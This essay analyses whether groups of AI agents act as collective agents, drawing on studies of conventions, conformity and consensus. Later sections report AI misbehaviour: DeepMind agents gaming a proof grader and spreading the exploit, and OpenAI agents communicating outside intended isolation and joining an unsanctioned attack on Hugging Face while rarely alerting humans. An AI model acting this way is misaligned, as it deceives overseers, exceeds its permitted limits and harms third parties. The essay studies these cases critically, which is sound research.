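The result explains why the learner as a whole has an incentive to influence the state of the world, even though a standard way of reading incentives from a causal diagram suggests that neither the actor nor the critic has one. A safety team that checked the two parts separately would miss this incentive. However, the one-agent model leaves out the critic and does not cover interventions on it. If someone froze the critic's predictions, the actor would follow them whatever the reward was, and the model would no longer describe the learner's behaviour correctly.

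### Why a shared goal is not enough

Members that want exactly the same thing do not always form a collective agent. Suppose two programs each choose one of two file formats. Both score 1 if they both choose the old format, 2 if they both choose the new one, and 0 if they choose differently. If both are using the old format, neither can do better by switching alone, so they may stay with it. A single agent choosing for both would always pick the new format. The one-agent model therefore gives a wrong prediction, and the pair is not a collective agent by the best-response standard.

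If each program instead chooses expecting the other to adapt to its choice, both pick the new format, and the one-agent model becomes a strong abstraction. So an observer needs to know the members' goals and something about how they respond to each other.

### When members cannot form an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result, their Proposition 16, that rules out collective agency in some cases. It has three assumptions.

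- The one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the detailed model.
- The simple model keeps all the detail of the inputs to the group's decision, so that no two different sets of inputs look the same in it.
- Each member follows a fixed rule, which would stay the same whatever happened to the rules that govern everything else.

If all three conditions hold, the group is at most a trivial agent. A group whose members never adapt their rules cannot adapt its own, unless the observer's translation loses detail about the inputs the members respond to. The proof compares any two situations in the simple model. Because the abstraction is strong, each situation can be produced by some intervention in the detailed model. The members follow the same rules in both situations, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. Since the translation keeps all the detail of the inputs, the group does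 too.

Suppose a building has two rooms, each with a heater that comes on below 18 degrees. If both rooms are at 15 degrees, both heaters come on. If one is at 20 and the other at 10, the average is still 15 but only one heater comes on. An observer who knew only the average temperature and how many heaters were on might conclude that the building's policy had changed, even though neither thermostat's setting had.

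The same caution applies to ants. If each ant follows fixed rules, the colony can count as a non-trivial agent under a strong one-agent model only if the model leaves out some detail of what the ants respond to. Such a model can still be useful, since simple models are meant to leave out detail, but some of the colony's apparent flexibility may come from how the observer describes it.

It is harder to say whether an AI agent built on a language model follows a fixed rule. The model may stay the same throughout a task, but the agent can read that circumstances have changed and act differently. The rule is fixed if the analyst counts that news as one of the agent's inputs, but seems to adapt if she leaves it out. Proposition 16 also does not show that members who adapt will form a collective agent. The two programs with their file formats, for example, may not.

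### Treating countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues next ask how well the test works when a one-agent model is only approximately right. Their example is a set of countries that each vote on how much to pollute. The simple model treats each country as an agent with the utility function

*U* = *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*²

where *q* is the country's own pollution and *Q* is the world total. *A* reflects how much the country gains from polluting, *B* how quickly those gains fall away, and *D* how much it minds the world total. A country does best where a little more pollution would bring no further gain, which is where *q* = *A*/2*B* − (*D*/*B*)*Q*. Adding this up over all countries gives the total:

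*Q* = ½(sum of *A*/*B*) ÷ (1 + sum of *D*/*B*)

If two countries each have *A* = 4, *B* = 1 and *D* = 1, their emissions total ½ × 8 ÷ 3 = 4/3, and each country emits 2 − 4/3 = 2/3. Suppose the first country's *A* then rises to 6.

| | First country | Second country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* = 4 in both | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| First country's *A* = 6 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 5/3 |

The second country halves its pollution although its own preferences have not changed, because it minds the world total and its neighbour has added to it. An observer could check this prediction. If a tax cut made the first country's citizens keener on polluting and the second country did not react, that would count against treating the second country as this kind of agent.

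In the detailed model, a voting method turns citizens' preferences into a national decision. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in all. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a neural network to translate each change into new values of *A*/*B* for the countries. They used 1,000 changes for training and 500 new ones for testing. As a baseline, they predicted that each change would have no effect on pollution.

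The paper compares three voting methods. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments give them an incentive to report honestly, and the country chooses the option that gives its citizens the highest total utility. Median voting selects the middle preference. Under a random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides for everyone.

| Voting method | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Change in error |
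|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

If a country repeatedly picks its dictator by lot, it has a clear goal at any one moment, because the dictator does. But the next dictator may have quite different preferences, and predictions based on the country's earlier goal will then be wrong. This suggests that a group is a collective agent only if its way of deciding preserves a goal from one occasion to the next.

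Jørgensen and colleagues knew in advance that the one-agent model was correct for VCG voting, because the citizens' utility functions add up to one of exactly the same form. The remaining error there comes from the network's imperfect learning. They had no such guarantee for median voting, so its 88.6% is more informative. The random dictator's poor result is partly due to noise. The citizens' gains from polluting ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and the interventions lowered them by at most 0.1, so the random choice of dictator could easily affect the outcome more than the intervention.

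A country under a permanent dictator would have passed the test perfectly, because its utility function would be the dictator's. The test can therefore show that a single goal predicts what a group does, but not that the goal belongs to the group rather than to one powerful member.

### Why a good fit does not prove a goal

Suppose the second country in the worked example ignores its neighbour and always emits 2/3. When the first country's *A* rises to 6, its best response is to emit 7/6. The second country has not behaved as the model predicted, but an analyst can still make the model fit by assuming that the second country's *A* rose from 4 to 5 at the same moment. The formulas then give exactly 7/6 and 2/3. For any pollution levels, one can find values of *A* that match them.

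In their simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues estimated *D*/*B* separately, from how each country responded to changes abroad. But their neural network could use changes in the preferences of all 1,000 citizens to set each country's *A*/*B*, so a change abroad could still alter a country's estimated goal. Testing on new interventions shows that the network had not just memorised the answers, but not that each country kept its own goal. A stricter test would let a country's *A*/*B* depend only on its own citizens.

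This problem also arises when researchers use causal abstraction to find out which algorithm a neural network has learned. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation between them can be as complex as one likes. In one experiment, they took untrained language models with random settings and matched them perfectly to an algorithm for a simple grammatical task that the models could not do.

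Their proof is about neural networks, not groups, but the remedy for both is to decide which translations to allow before seeing the results. Jørgensen and colleagues put no general limit on translations because they think the right limits depend on the case. This is reasonable for a definition, but it means someone who reports a collective agent should also report how freely they could translate.

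Even with a fixed translation, the test concerns only behaviour. A country whose officials looked up the pollution level in a table would pass if the table had the right number for every case. List and Pettit would ask whether anything in the country represented the world total and the country's aims.

### Measuring what members provide only together

Another approach is to look for signs that a group is more than a collection of individuals, without assuming that it has a goal. Suppose that a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up. The position of one switch gives no information about whether the light is on, but the two positions together determine it. Information that parts provide only together is *synergistic*. Two thermometers side by side provide *redundant* information, because either one gives the temperature. Information that only one part provides is *unique*.

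For two parts, the total information about an outcome is the sum of the redundant information, the synergistic information and each part's unique information. Researchers can measure the total and what each part reveals alone, but that gives only three equations for four unknowns, so they also need a definition of redundancy. A common choice is the smaller of the amounts that the two parts reveal alone. Each switch alone reveals nothing about the light, so the redundant and unique information are zero and the one bit of total information is all synergistic.

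Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy over time in groups of AI agents. For each pair of agents, he measured how much information about what the two would do next came only from combining their current guesses. He also measured how well the group's error predicted its next error, then subtracted how well each agent's guess predicted that next error separately. A positive result means the whole predicts its future better than the sum of its parts does. But this method can hide synergy because it subtracts redundant information once for every agent that provides it.

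The agents played a guessing game that researchers had earlier used with people. Ten agents each choose a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They do not know one another's guesses or how many agents there are.

Agents do badly in this game if they are too alike. Suppose the target is 134 and all ten agents keep guessing the middle of the remaining range. They all guess 25, then 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14. The last two guesses give totals of 130 and 140. They can never reach 134 this way, because ten equal guesses always add up to a multiple of ten. Some agents need to guess differently from others, for example six guessing 13 and four guessing 14.

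Riedl randomly varied the instructions across three conditions, each with 200 groups built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In the first, groups received only the rules and some advice on strategy. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the third, agents had personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and to complement them. Psychologists call reasoning about other minds *theory of mind*.

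### What the guessing game found

The instructions changed how the groups behaved but did not significantly change how often they succeeded. Agents with personas differed more consistently from one another, with some tending to guess high and others low, and the theory-of-mind instruction strengthened these differences. The guesses of three agents, taken together, helped to predict the group's next error only in the theory-of-mind groups. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn an aggregate of agents into what he calls a "higher-order" collective.

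His evidence for synergy is less clear. On the measure based on the group's error, only about 3.5% of groups were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance. The evidence for synergy comes from pooling the groups, which gave significant results in all three conditions. So the measure may detect a tendency across hundreds of groups, but an observer could not use it to learn much about any one of them.

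When each group was tested individually, the pair-based measure was significant in 37% of the groups with plain instructions, 44% of those with personas, and only 18% of the theory-of-mind groups, which showed the clearest coordination. In the theory-of-mind groups, a third agent also added no information about the next error beyond what the best pair provided. Riedl suggests that these agents had aligned themselves with the shared feedback, which made them stable as a group but partly redundant.

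The results also depend on how one processes the data. Riedl normally sorted guesses into two categories, high and low. When he used three and removed steady trends over time, the theory-of-mind groups were the only ones without significant synergy between pairs. Only those groups had it when he instead removed what ten simple number-guessing programs would have done. He considers the second analysis stricter, which is plausible, but someone who had run only the first could have drawn the opposite conclusion.

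Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. This makes sense in a game where agents have to pursue the same target in different ways. With three other models, including Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, groups succeeded in 51% to 75% of games, depending on the model and the instructions. Groups using the small model Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in at most 14% and usually swung between too high and too low. All these models are much less capable than those of 2026, and Riedl tested only one game.

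### Why synergy is not agency

The two switches and their light have the maximum possible synergy, but nobody would call them an agent. Riedl warns against reading sophisticated cognition or consciousness into his results, and notes that similar structures arise in very simple systems.

Synergy can also appear between a person and a chatbot. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, reinterpret a study in which people answered questions alone and then with an AI system. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone. On the hardest questions, 31% to 38% of answers went from wrong to right. Riedl and Rosas argue that the pair must have had information that neither had separately. They also find that only the people adapted to their partner. Working well together gives no reason to think that the pair had formed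 a third agent.

A group may also be an agent without much synergy. Riedl and Rosas point out that perfectly synchronised copies of one AI system would provide only redundant information. Yet a single goal might predict the copies' joint behaviour very well. An observer who searched for collective agents by measuring synergy could therefore miss a large group of identical copies that acted as one.

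Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory leaves the observer to choose what counts as a part, which outcome to measure and over what period. The causal test also requires the analyst to choose the variables and the translation. An observer could treat each AI agent as a part, or each team of agents, or the agents together with the people who supervise them, and reach different verdicts. These verdicts are not arbitrary, because once the observer has made these choices, the predictions can still turn out to be wrong.

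### What a test on AI agents would need

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published work that applies the causal test to groups of language-model agents. Jørgensen and colleagues only suggest some uses. One is to check for collusion in *debate*, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can spot errors. The method could fail if the debaters were secretly acting as one agent with another aim. Another use is to look for unexpected goals in networks whose agents share messages or memory.

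The causal models are hard to apply in practice. They describe agents that have settled into a stable pattern, but agents that are still learning from one another may keep changing their strategies, sometimes in cycles. Researchers would also need to intervene many times, because a record of past behaviour would not show what the group would have done in other circumstances.

The guessing game would be a simple place to start. Once a group had found a number, an experimenter could secretly make three of the agents guess five too high and see whether the other seven brought the total back down. The experimenter could then compare the predictions from treating the group as a single agent trying to hit the target with those from treating it as ten agents searching separately.

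Even a clear success would be limited evidence, because every agent is already instructed to help the group reach the number. For AI safety, the greater worry is a group with a goal that none of its members has. To test for that, researchers would have to give the members other goals, as the actor and the critic have, and check whether a single goal that no member had still predicted the group's behaviour.

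## What happens when many AI agents interact?

Researchers have watched groups of language-model agents settle on names, follow majorities, cheat and protest about cheating. If a hundred agents do the same thing, they may be copying one another, keeping to a convention, pursuing a shared goal or carrying out a decision they made together. Only the last resembles the film club's committee voting for a projector.

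### The naming game

Much of the evidence comes from a simple game. An experimenter picks two players at random from a group, and each player chooses a name from the same list without knowing the other's choice. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ, and each then sees what the other chose. The experimenter then picks another pair. Groups of people come to settle on one name, even though no name is better than any other and nobody earns anything for getting the whole group to agree.

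In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had AI agents play this *naming game*. Most groups had 24 agents and a list of ten letters to use as names. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, either Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.1 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each agent could see its last five games, including its partners' choices and its score. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The instructions told each agent to maximise its own points and did not mention a group.

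With every model, groups settled on a single letter as the name, and all except those running Llama 2 did so within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also converged. In tests of Llama 3.1 with two names to choose from, an agent whose first choice had matched its partner's repeated it 99.4% of the time, and one whose choice had failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. When a name happens to produce a few early matches, more agents repeat it, which produces more matches, until everyone uses it.

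The shared letter is a convention, because each agent benefits from using it only as long as its partners use it too. But everyone in a queue knows that there is one, even someone who pushes in, whereas these agents had no information that a group existed. So they couldn't treat the letter as the group's rule or object when another agent broke it.

### Biases that appear only in groups

Groups running the same model kept settling on the same few letters, even though all the letters were equally good and chance alone should have decided which one won. Ashery and colleagues traced this in a version with two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. By their third game they chose it 56.3% of the time, because they treated mirror-image experiences differently. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q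 against M chose M next in 85% of cases, but an agent with the same history and the letters swapped chose Q in only 45%. This small bias meant that agents encountered M more often, and they copied the letters they encountered.

A safety test of one agent with an empty memory would have found no preference. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, examines how a group's preference depends on the number of agents. The researchers measured how likely a model was to give each of two words after each of the 1,365 possible memories of up to five games. This let them simulate very large groups without running the model each time. They did this for four models (Qwen QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) and eleven pairs of words.

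Interaction sometimes strengthened a preference the agents already had, sometimes created one, and in a few cases reversed one. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were also more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" about 60% of the time in groups of three, 72% in groups of ten, 98% in groups of 100, and practically always in groups of 1,000. Luck in the first few games can decide the result in a small group, but it averages out in a large one, where a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories is enough to decide it.

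A group that ends up with a word its members started out disliking is different from a group with what List and Pettit call a mind of its own, though the two may seem alike. When the company in the invoice example decides to pay, two of its three reviewers still think it should not. In the naming game, the agents change their choices as they play until they all use the winning word, so the group's view matches its members' views. City St George's, the London university where some of the team work, explains the findings by saying that nobody can understand a traffic jam by studying one car. The comparison is fair, and like the group in the naming game, a traffic jam is not an agent.

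### How a few agents can change a convention

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a convention holds. They let a group settle on one letter, then introduced a *committed minority* of agents that always gave the other letter. An ordinary agent that keeps meeting committed ones loses points until its short memory holds enough failures for it to try the new letter. If there are few committed agents, it soon meets partners that still use the old letter and switches back, so the group remains mixed. If there are more than a certain number of committed agents, the agents that have switched start to meet each other, and the whole group adopts the new letter.

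In a similar experiment with people, the committed minority had to reach about 25% of the group to overturn a convention. With AI agents, the threshold depended heavily on the model and on which letter the group had settled on. In groups of 48 agents running Llama 3 70B, one committed agent, or about 2% of the group, was enough to overturn the weaker letter. One convention among Llama 2 agents gave way only when committed agents made up 67% of the group. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents.

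The experimenters chose the new letter and imposed it through a few agents that ignored everyone else, though someone who saw only the change might say that the group had changed its mind. The experiment also leaves a lot out. Any agent could meet any other, all of them ran on the same model, and only points depended on the letters.

### Following the majority

In the naming game, an agent is rewarded for matching its partner. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, studied agents without that incentive. They gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z", splitting the group evenly. Then they picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the others with their current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, no reward and no instruction to agree. *Science Advances* published a version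 of the study in 2026.

The researchers summarise how each model behaves with one number, the *majority force* β. Let *m* be the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is then approximately

*P* = ½[tanh(β*m*) + 1]

The same formula describes how atoms in a magnet line up with one another. If β is 0, the agent is equally likely to pick either opinion. Suppose 60% of the group holds the first opinion, so *m* is 0.2. With β = 0.5, an agent picks that opinion 55% of the time, and the majority shrinks. With β = 1, it does so 60% of the time, and the majority stays about the same. With β = 2, it does so 69% of the time, and the majority grows. β must therefore be above 1 for the group to move towards one opinion instead of drifting.

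A group can reach a large majority more easily than complete agreement. With β = 2, a group settles with about 98% of its members on one side. In a group of 50, about one member disagrees at any moment, so sometimes nobody does and the group is unanimous. In a group of 1,000, about 20 disagree, and they will almost never all switch sides at once. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that a group of *N* agents needs a β of about ½ ln *N* to agree completely, which is roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows. So each model has a group size beyond which complete agreement would take impractically long.

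| Model | Largest group that can agree completely |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not reached at 1,000, the largest size tested |

All ten models in the study date from 2023 or the first half of 2024. The limit rose steeply with a model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, so it may well be higher for 2026 models, but the study did not test them.

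AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release from the researchers' university, makes the agents sound more partisan than they were by describing groups above the limit as splitting into two factions that each stick to their decision. The agents had no memory, so they could not stick to a decision, and those in the minority at one moment might rejoin the majority at the next. In the preprint, 150 Llama 3 70B agents break up into smaller and smaller groups only because the simulation separates them by opinion whenever they fail to agree.

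The study compares these limits with Dunbar's number, a disputed estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 300 stable relationships. The comparison is loose because, as ScienceAlert points out, people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while these agents only read a list of choices. De Marzo told the site that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

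Adding agents made agreement harder in De Marzo's experiment but made the result more predictable in the naming game. This is probably because De Marzo's agents read a list that gets longer as the group grows, while an agent in the naming game remembers five partners whether the group has 20 members or 2,000.

### When the majority is wrong

*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up studies, neither yet peer-reviewed, in which following the crowd could do more harm than it does when the choice is between "k" and "z". In the first, models answered simple visual questions, such as which of two lines matched a third in length. Alone, they were right every time. They began to give wrong answers when the researchers told them that a group of other participants had done so, and did this more often if the others were supposedly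 "scientists" or "judges" than if they were "kids" or "chatbots". So the models gave weight to status as well as numbers. They were deferring about facts, though, and the study does not show that an agent would obey a judge's order.

In the second study, nine models had to choose one opinion from each of 100 pairs, on subjects such as environmental policy and social justice. Groups of 50 agents often got stuck for a long time in positions that went against their members' own leanings or safety training. A few stubborn agents could push a group into such a position, and the group stayed there after the researchers removed them. None of the remaining agents was promoting the position, but each kept to it because it was following the others.

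People in mixed groups may resist this a little more. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, a 2026 experiment, had people and AI agents talk in pairs over 40 rounds and measured how similar their descriptions became. People were less willing to adopt wording from a partner they judged to be an AI, but this reluctance weakened when AI agents made up a large share of the group.

### When agents have to reach an agreement

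AI agents converge more easily than they deliberately agree. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of agents could settle on a number when every member exchanged messages with all the others. The agents had no preference for any particular number. Some groups also contained "Byzantine" agents, which may mislead the rest. Over hundreds of simulations, the groups could not reliably reach a valid agreement even when every member was honest, and larger groups did worse. Groups that failed mostly stalled or ran out of time, and rarely agreed on a corrupted number.

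This fits poorly with the idea that AI agents naturally form collectives. De Marzo's agents could become unanimous without any of them noticing, but a group that has to make a decision also needs to finish making it. Anthropic reports a related weakness. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a clear request and a clear result, but they struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals.

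### Cheating and protest among 100 agents

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a case study that comes closer to real work. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, the researchers gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematical problems, ranging from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, send each other private messages and read a shared library that included every proof the automatic grader accepted. The researchers told the agents that proofs had to be genuine and that any attempt to get round the checks would earn nothing.

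After 57 minutes, the group had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a way to make the grader accept false proofs. The method spread through the library and later through messages, and within 27 minutes the grader had marked the other 34 problems as solved.

| What the agents did | Share of the group |
|---|---|
| Used the false method readily | 9% |
| Hesitated, then used it | 5% |
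| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never learned of it | 62% |

The agents that hesitated had seen false proofs enter the library, and some concluded that the threat to withhold credit was a bluff. They were also losing problems to other agents. A problem left the pool as soon as any agent filed an accepted proof, so an honest agent could work on one for some time and then lose it.

The objectors also protested. One reported the cheating to the organisers, demanded disqualifications and wrote in its journal that it would stop proving until integrity returned. Another denounced the cheating on the public board. A third asked the organisers to strip the cheats of credit and reopen the problems, though it suspected that the exercise was a test of alignment. The Indian Express adds that objectors audited the false proofs, and that some of them proposed repairs to the grader. None of this stopped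 the cheating. Nobody was watching the organisers' feedback channel, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that had filed it.

The swarm cheated, judging by its output, but only 14 of the 100 agents used the cheating method, 24 opposed it, and most knew nothing about it. It is therefore false to say that the swarm wanted to cheat, if that means that its members wanted to.

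Dissent does not rule out a collective will, since the company in the invoice example can decide against the views of most of its reviewers. But the reviewers have a procedure for settling disagreements, which the DeepMind agents lacked. The grader, not the group, let false proofs into the library. The objectors took their formal complaints to the human organisers, who were outside the group.

The disagreement also shows that copies of one model do not always act alike. All 100 agents ran on the same model and were under the same prohibition on cheating, but they came across different things at different times and reacted differently. An investigator who questioned only one of them afterwards might have found an enthusiastic cheat, a boycotter or an agent that was unaware of the disagreement.

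Treating the group as one agent with a single goal could still help predict part of what happened. The goal "get as many problems as possible marked as solved" fits the last 27 minutes fairly well. But it would not lead anyone to expect a boycott, and its predictions would have been wrong if the objectors had been able to remove proofs. Rerunning the experiment with objectors who can remove proofs would help show how far the one-agent description holds.

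### Moltbook

Researchers chose the task in all these experiments, but Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, has no set task. It works like Reddit, with agents posting, commenting, voting and forming communities. In *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) count six academic publications on it within fourteen days, so some of the research describes the site's first weeks.

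*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments. Since there are far more agents than posts, many agents never started a discussion. Posts average about eight comments each, but *Superminds Test* found that most posts got no response, so a minority of posts probably attract most of the comments.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether any of this is social, meaning sustained exchange in which participants respond to one another. Its results could mean either that Moltbook is mostly a thin imitation of social media or that agents have social behaviour that looks very different from human conversation. Ting (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, leans towards the second view and thinks comparisons with human networks are not very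 useful, because agents have different motivations. That may be right, but anyone who claims that the agents have formed a society still needs to show that the agents change what they do because of one another, which a count of comments does not show.

There also seems to be no reliable figure for how much of the activity on Moltbook people direct. Only agents post there, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes the platform as having no human users in the loop, but a person can tell an agent what to post. Agents can register a link to a human operator, and many are also used as personal assistants or coding tools.

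Some of the most prominent accounts on Moltbook look like somebody's projects, although a profile cannot prove who is behind the posts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks agents by how often they fall on the shortest path between two others in the network. The top-ranked account describes itself as an independent cultural publication, and the third is the same publication's "Editor-in-Chief". Other high-ranking accounts help agents launch digital tokens or tip each other. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) raises the question of whether Moltbook's structure comes from decentralised interaction or from promotion and coordination outside the site. Until this is known, Moltbook is better described as a mixed network of people and AI systems than as a society of AI systems.

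### Imitation, convention, shared goal and joint decision

Four friends are having dinner before a play. One orders the fish because the man beside him did, which is *imitation*. They follow a *convention* of passing dishes to the left, because dishes collide if anyone goes the other way. They all want to reach the theatre on time, which is a *shared goal*, but each could pursue it alone. They make a *joint decision* only when the waiter offers dessert and they vote to skip it, with the one who wanted cake going along with the others.

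An observer can often tell imitation, convention, shared goals and joint decisions apart by changing the conditions and seeing how members respond. Imitators need only an example to copy, while people following a convention have a reason to stop when the others do. Members with a shared goal will look for another route if the first one is blocked. A sign of a joint decision is that members who disagreed with it comply anyway.

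| Study | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Ashery and colleagues; Flint and colleagues | Convention: an agent gained points only by matching its partner |
| De Marzo and colleagues | Imitation: an agent gained nothing by matching the others |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Attempts at a joint decision, which often failed |
| DeepMind's 100 agents | Imitation of the false method, and attempts to enforce a rule against it, but no joint decision |
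| Moltbook research | A lot of posting, but no clear case of a shared goal or joint decision |

Shared goals are the hardest to identify. The agents in Riedl's guessing game had a shared goal because it was in their instructions. DeepMind's agents worked on the same problems but also competed for credit, which makes them more like rival mathematicians than a research team. None of these studies shows a group acquiring a goal that nobody had assigned to it.

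The objectors in the DeepMind study came closest to treating a rule as binding on the whole group. They followed it to their own disadvantage, criticised others for breaking it and asked for penalties, which is more than any agent did in the naming game. But the rule came from the researchers' instructions, not from the group.

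## Did the OpenAI agents of July 2026 form a collective with authority?

OpenAI meant to keep the agents that attacked Hugging Face isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test, but they communicated anyway. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the agents organised themselves. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' messages and reasoning records.

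OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the test. Between 8 and 13 July, a small fraction of them, about 1,200, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. DeepMind, by contrast, had set up a message board for its agents. About 700 of the 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack.

### Rules, coordinators and volunteers

By the investigators' rough count, most of the messages shared information or ideas (about 37,400) or asked for something (about 19,300). Only about 3,800 dealt with coordination, such as claiming a job or telling others to wait.

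The agents developed a few norms for managing the things they shared. An "owner" looked after a piece of work, and agents used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone for now, STOP to tell them to break off, and VETO to block a proposal. In one team, only agent B was supposed to write to a shared store. When a file that B looked after disappeared and B did not answer, its teammate D had a copy but hesitated to use it, unsure whether breaking the one-writer rule was worse than leaving the file missing. D recalled that another agent had once waited before acting in an emergency, so it announced a countdown. Nobody objected, and D restored the file. B later returned, thanked D and said it would hold off writing.

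The norms often worked less well than this. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and took their silence as consent. Another found that someone had changed its files despite its HOLD, and suspected a reckless or malicious peer.

The most visible coordinator in the early days was PHASEONE[big]. (The brackets replace part of its name that OpenAI redacted.) It had the same task as the agent that started the message board, but a much larger budget, so the older agent handed over its notes. PHASEONE[big] decided to delegate rather than "own everything". Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and that its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July. Agents often passed on parts of the work it gave them. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received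 work that derived from PHASEONE[big]. It sent some assignments during the attack on Hugging Face, but other agents were the main coordinators by then.

Some agents ran experiments that could end their own runs, to learn something useful to the others. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left. One volunteer announced a dangerous test and never reported back, and its peers soon warned everyone not to repeat it. Another, KAM1196A, promised to run an experiment and wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective." It then tried to put the experiment off for two hours. A peer urged it to honour its commitment, arguing that KAM1196A had already spoiled its own chances in the test and that the result would help hundreds. KAM1196A's reasoning ends with it deciding to go ahead, but the investigators are not certain that it ran the experiment.

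Other agents put their own tasks first. One proposed a kind of risky experiment that several others then tried, but it cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its work because it thought the risk was too high.

At least one agent refused to join the attack because it concluded that the attack was malicious. Another took part but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked its team for "CONSENT or VETO". Although an agent called 38148c had made one of the first breakthroughs in the attack, it vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access to something). The third agent then dropped the idea.

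Misgivings rarely changed what the agents did. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task but carried on. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. A few instead posted their concerns on the message board, which they seemed to regard as what the investigators called "a reasonable authority". The objectors in DeepMind's study, by contrast, had written to the organisers.

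### Limits of the evidence

The main figures are fairly reliable. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and, for 99 of them, found the agent that had likely written the message among their roughly 1,300 transcripts. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the message board during the main period.

The evidence about why the agents acted as they did is weaker. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on, to read them and pick out interesting passages. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators worry that it made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was. They could check only some of its work. They also had it search every transcript for team structures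 and for large joint projects. The results of those two searches would have been especially useful for this question, but the investigators had little time to read them.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. OpenAI allowed the investigators to quote 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and they paraphrased others. They say that, except where noted, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. But even faithful excerpts cannot show how often agents deferred to the group, because the search targeted striking cases. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what made it act.

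### Rules that came back to the agents

Grinbaum interprets the incident using the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy's idea of *self-transcendence*. Members of a group create an order through their dealings with one another, and the order then constrains them as if it came from outside. In a market, for example, traders' bids set the price, but each trader has to take the price as given.

On this account, the same thing happened with HOLD. An agent saw others use the word in a certain way and copied them, which made the usage firmer. Agents that arrived later found a rule already in place. Grinbaum distinguishes the message board, which is only a piece of technology, from "the Board", the social entity that he thinks formed through its use. He treats the Board as an entity because nobody designed it, it outlasted individual agents, it was one thing with different roles inside it, and its demands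 changed what agents did.

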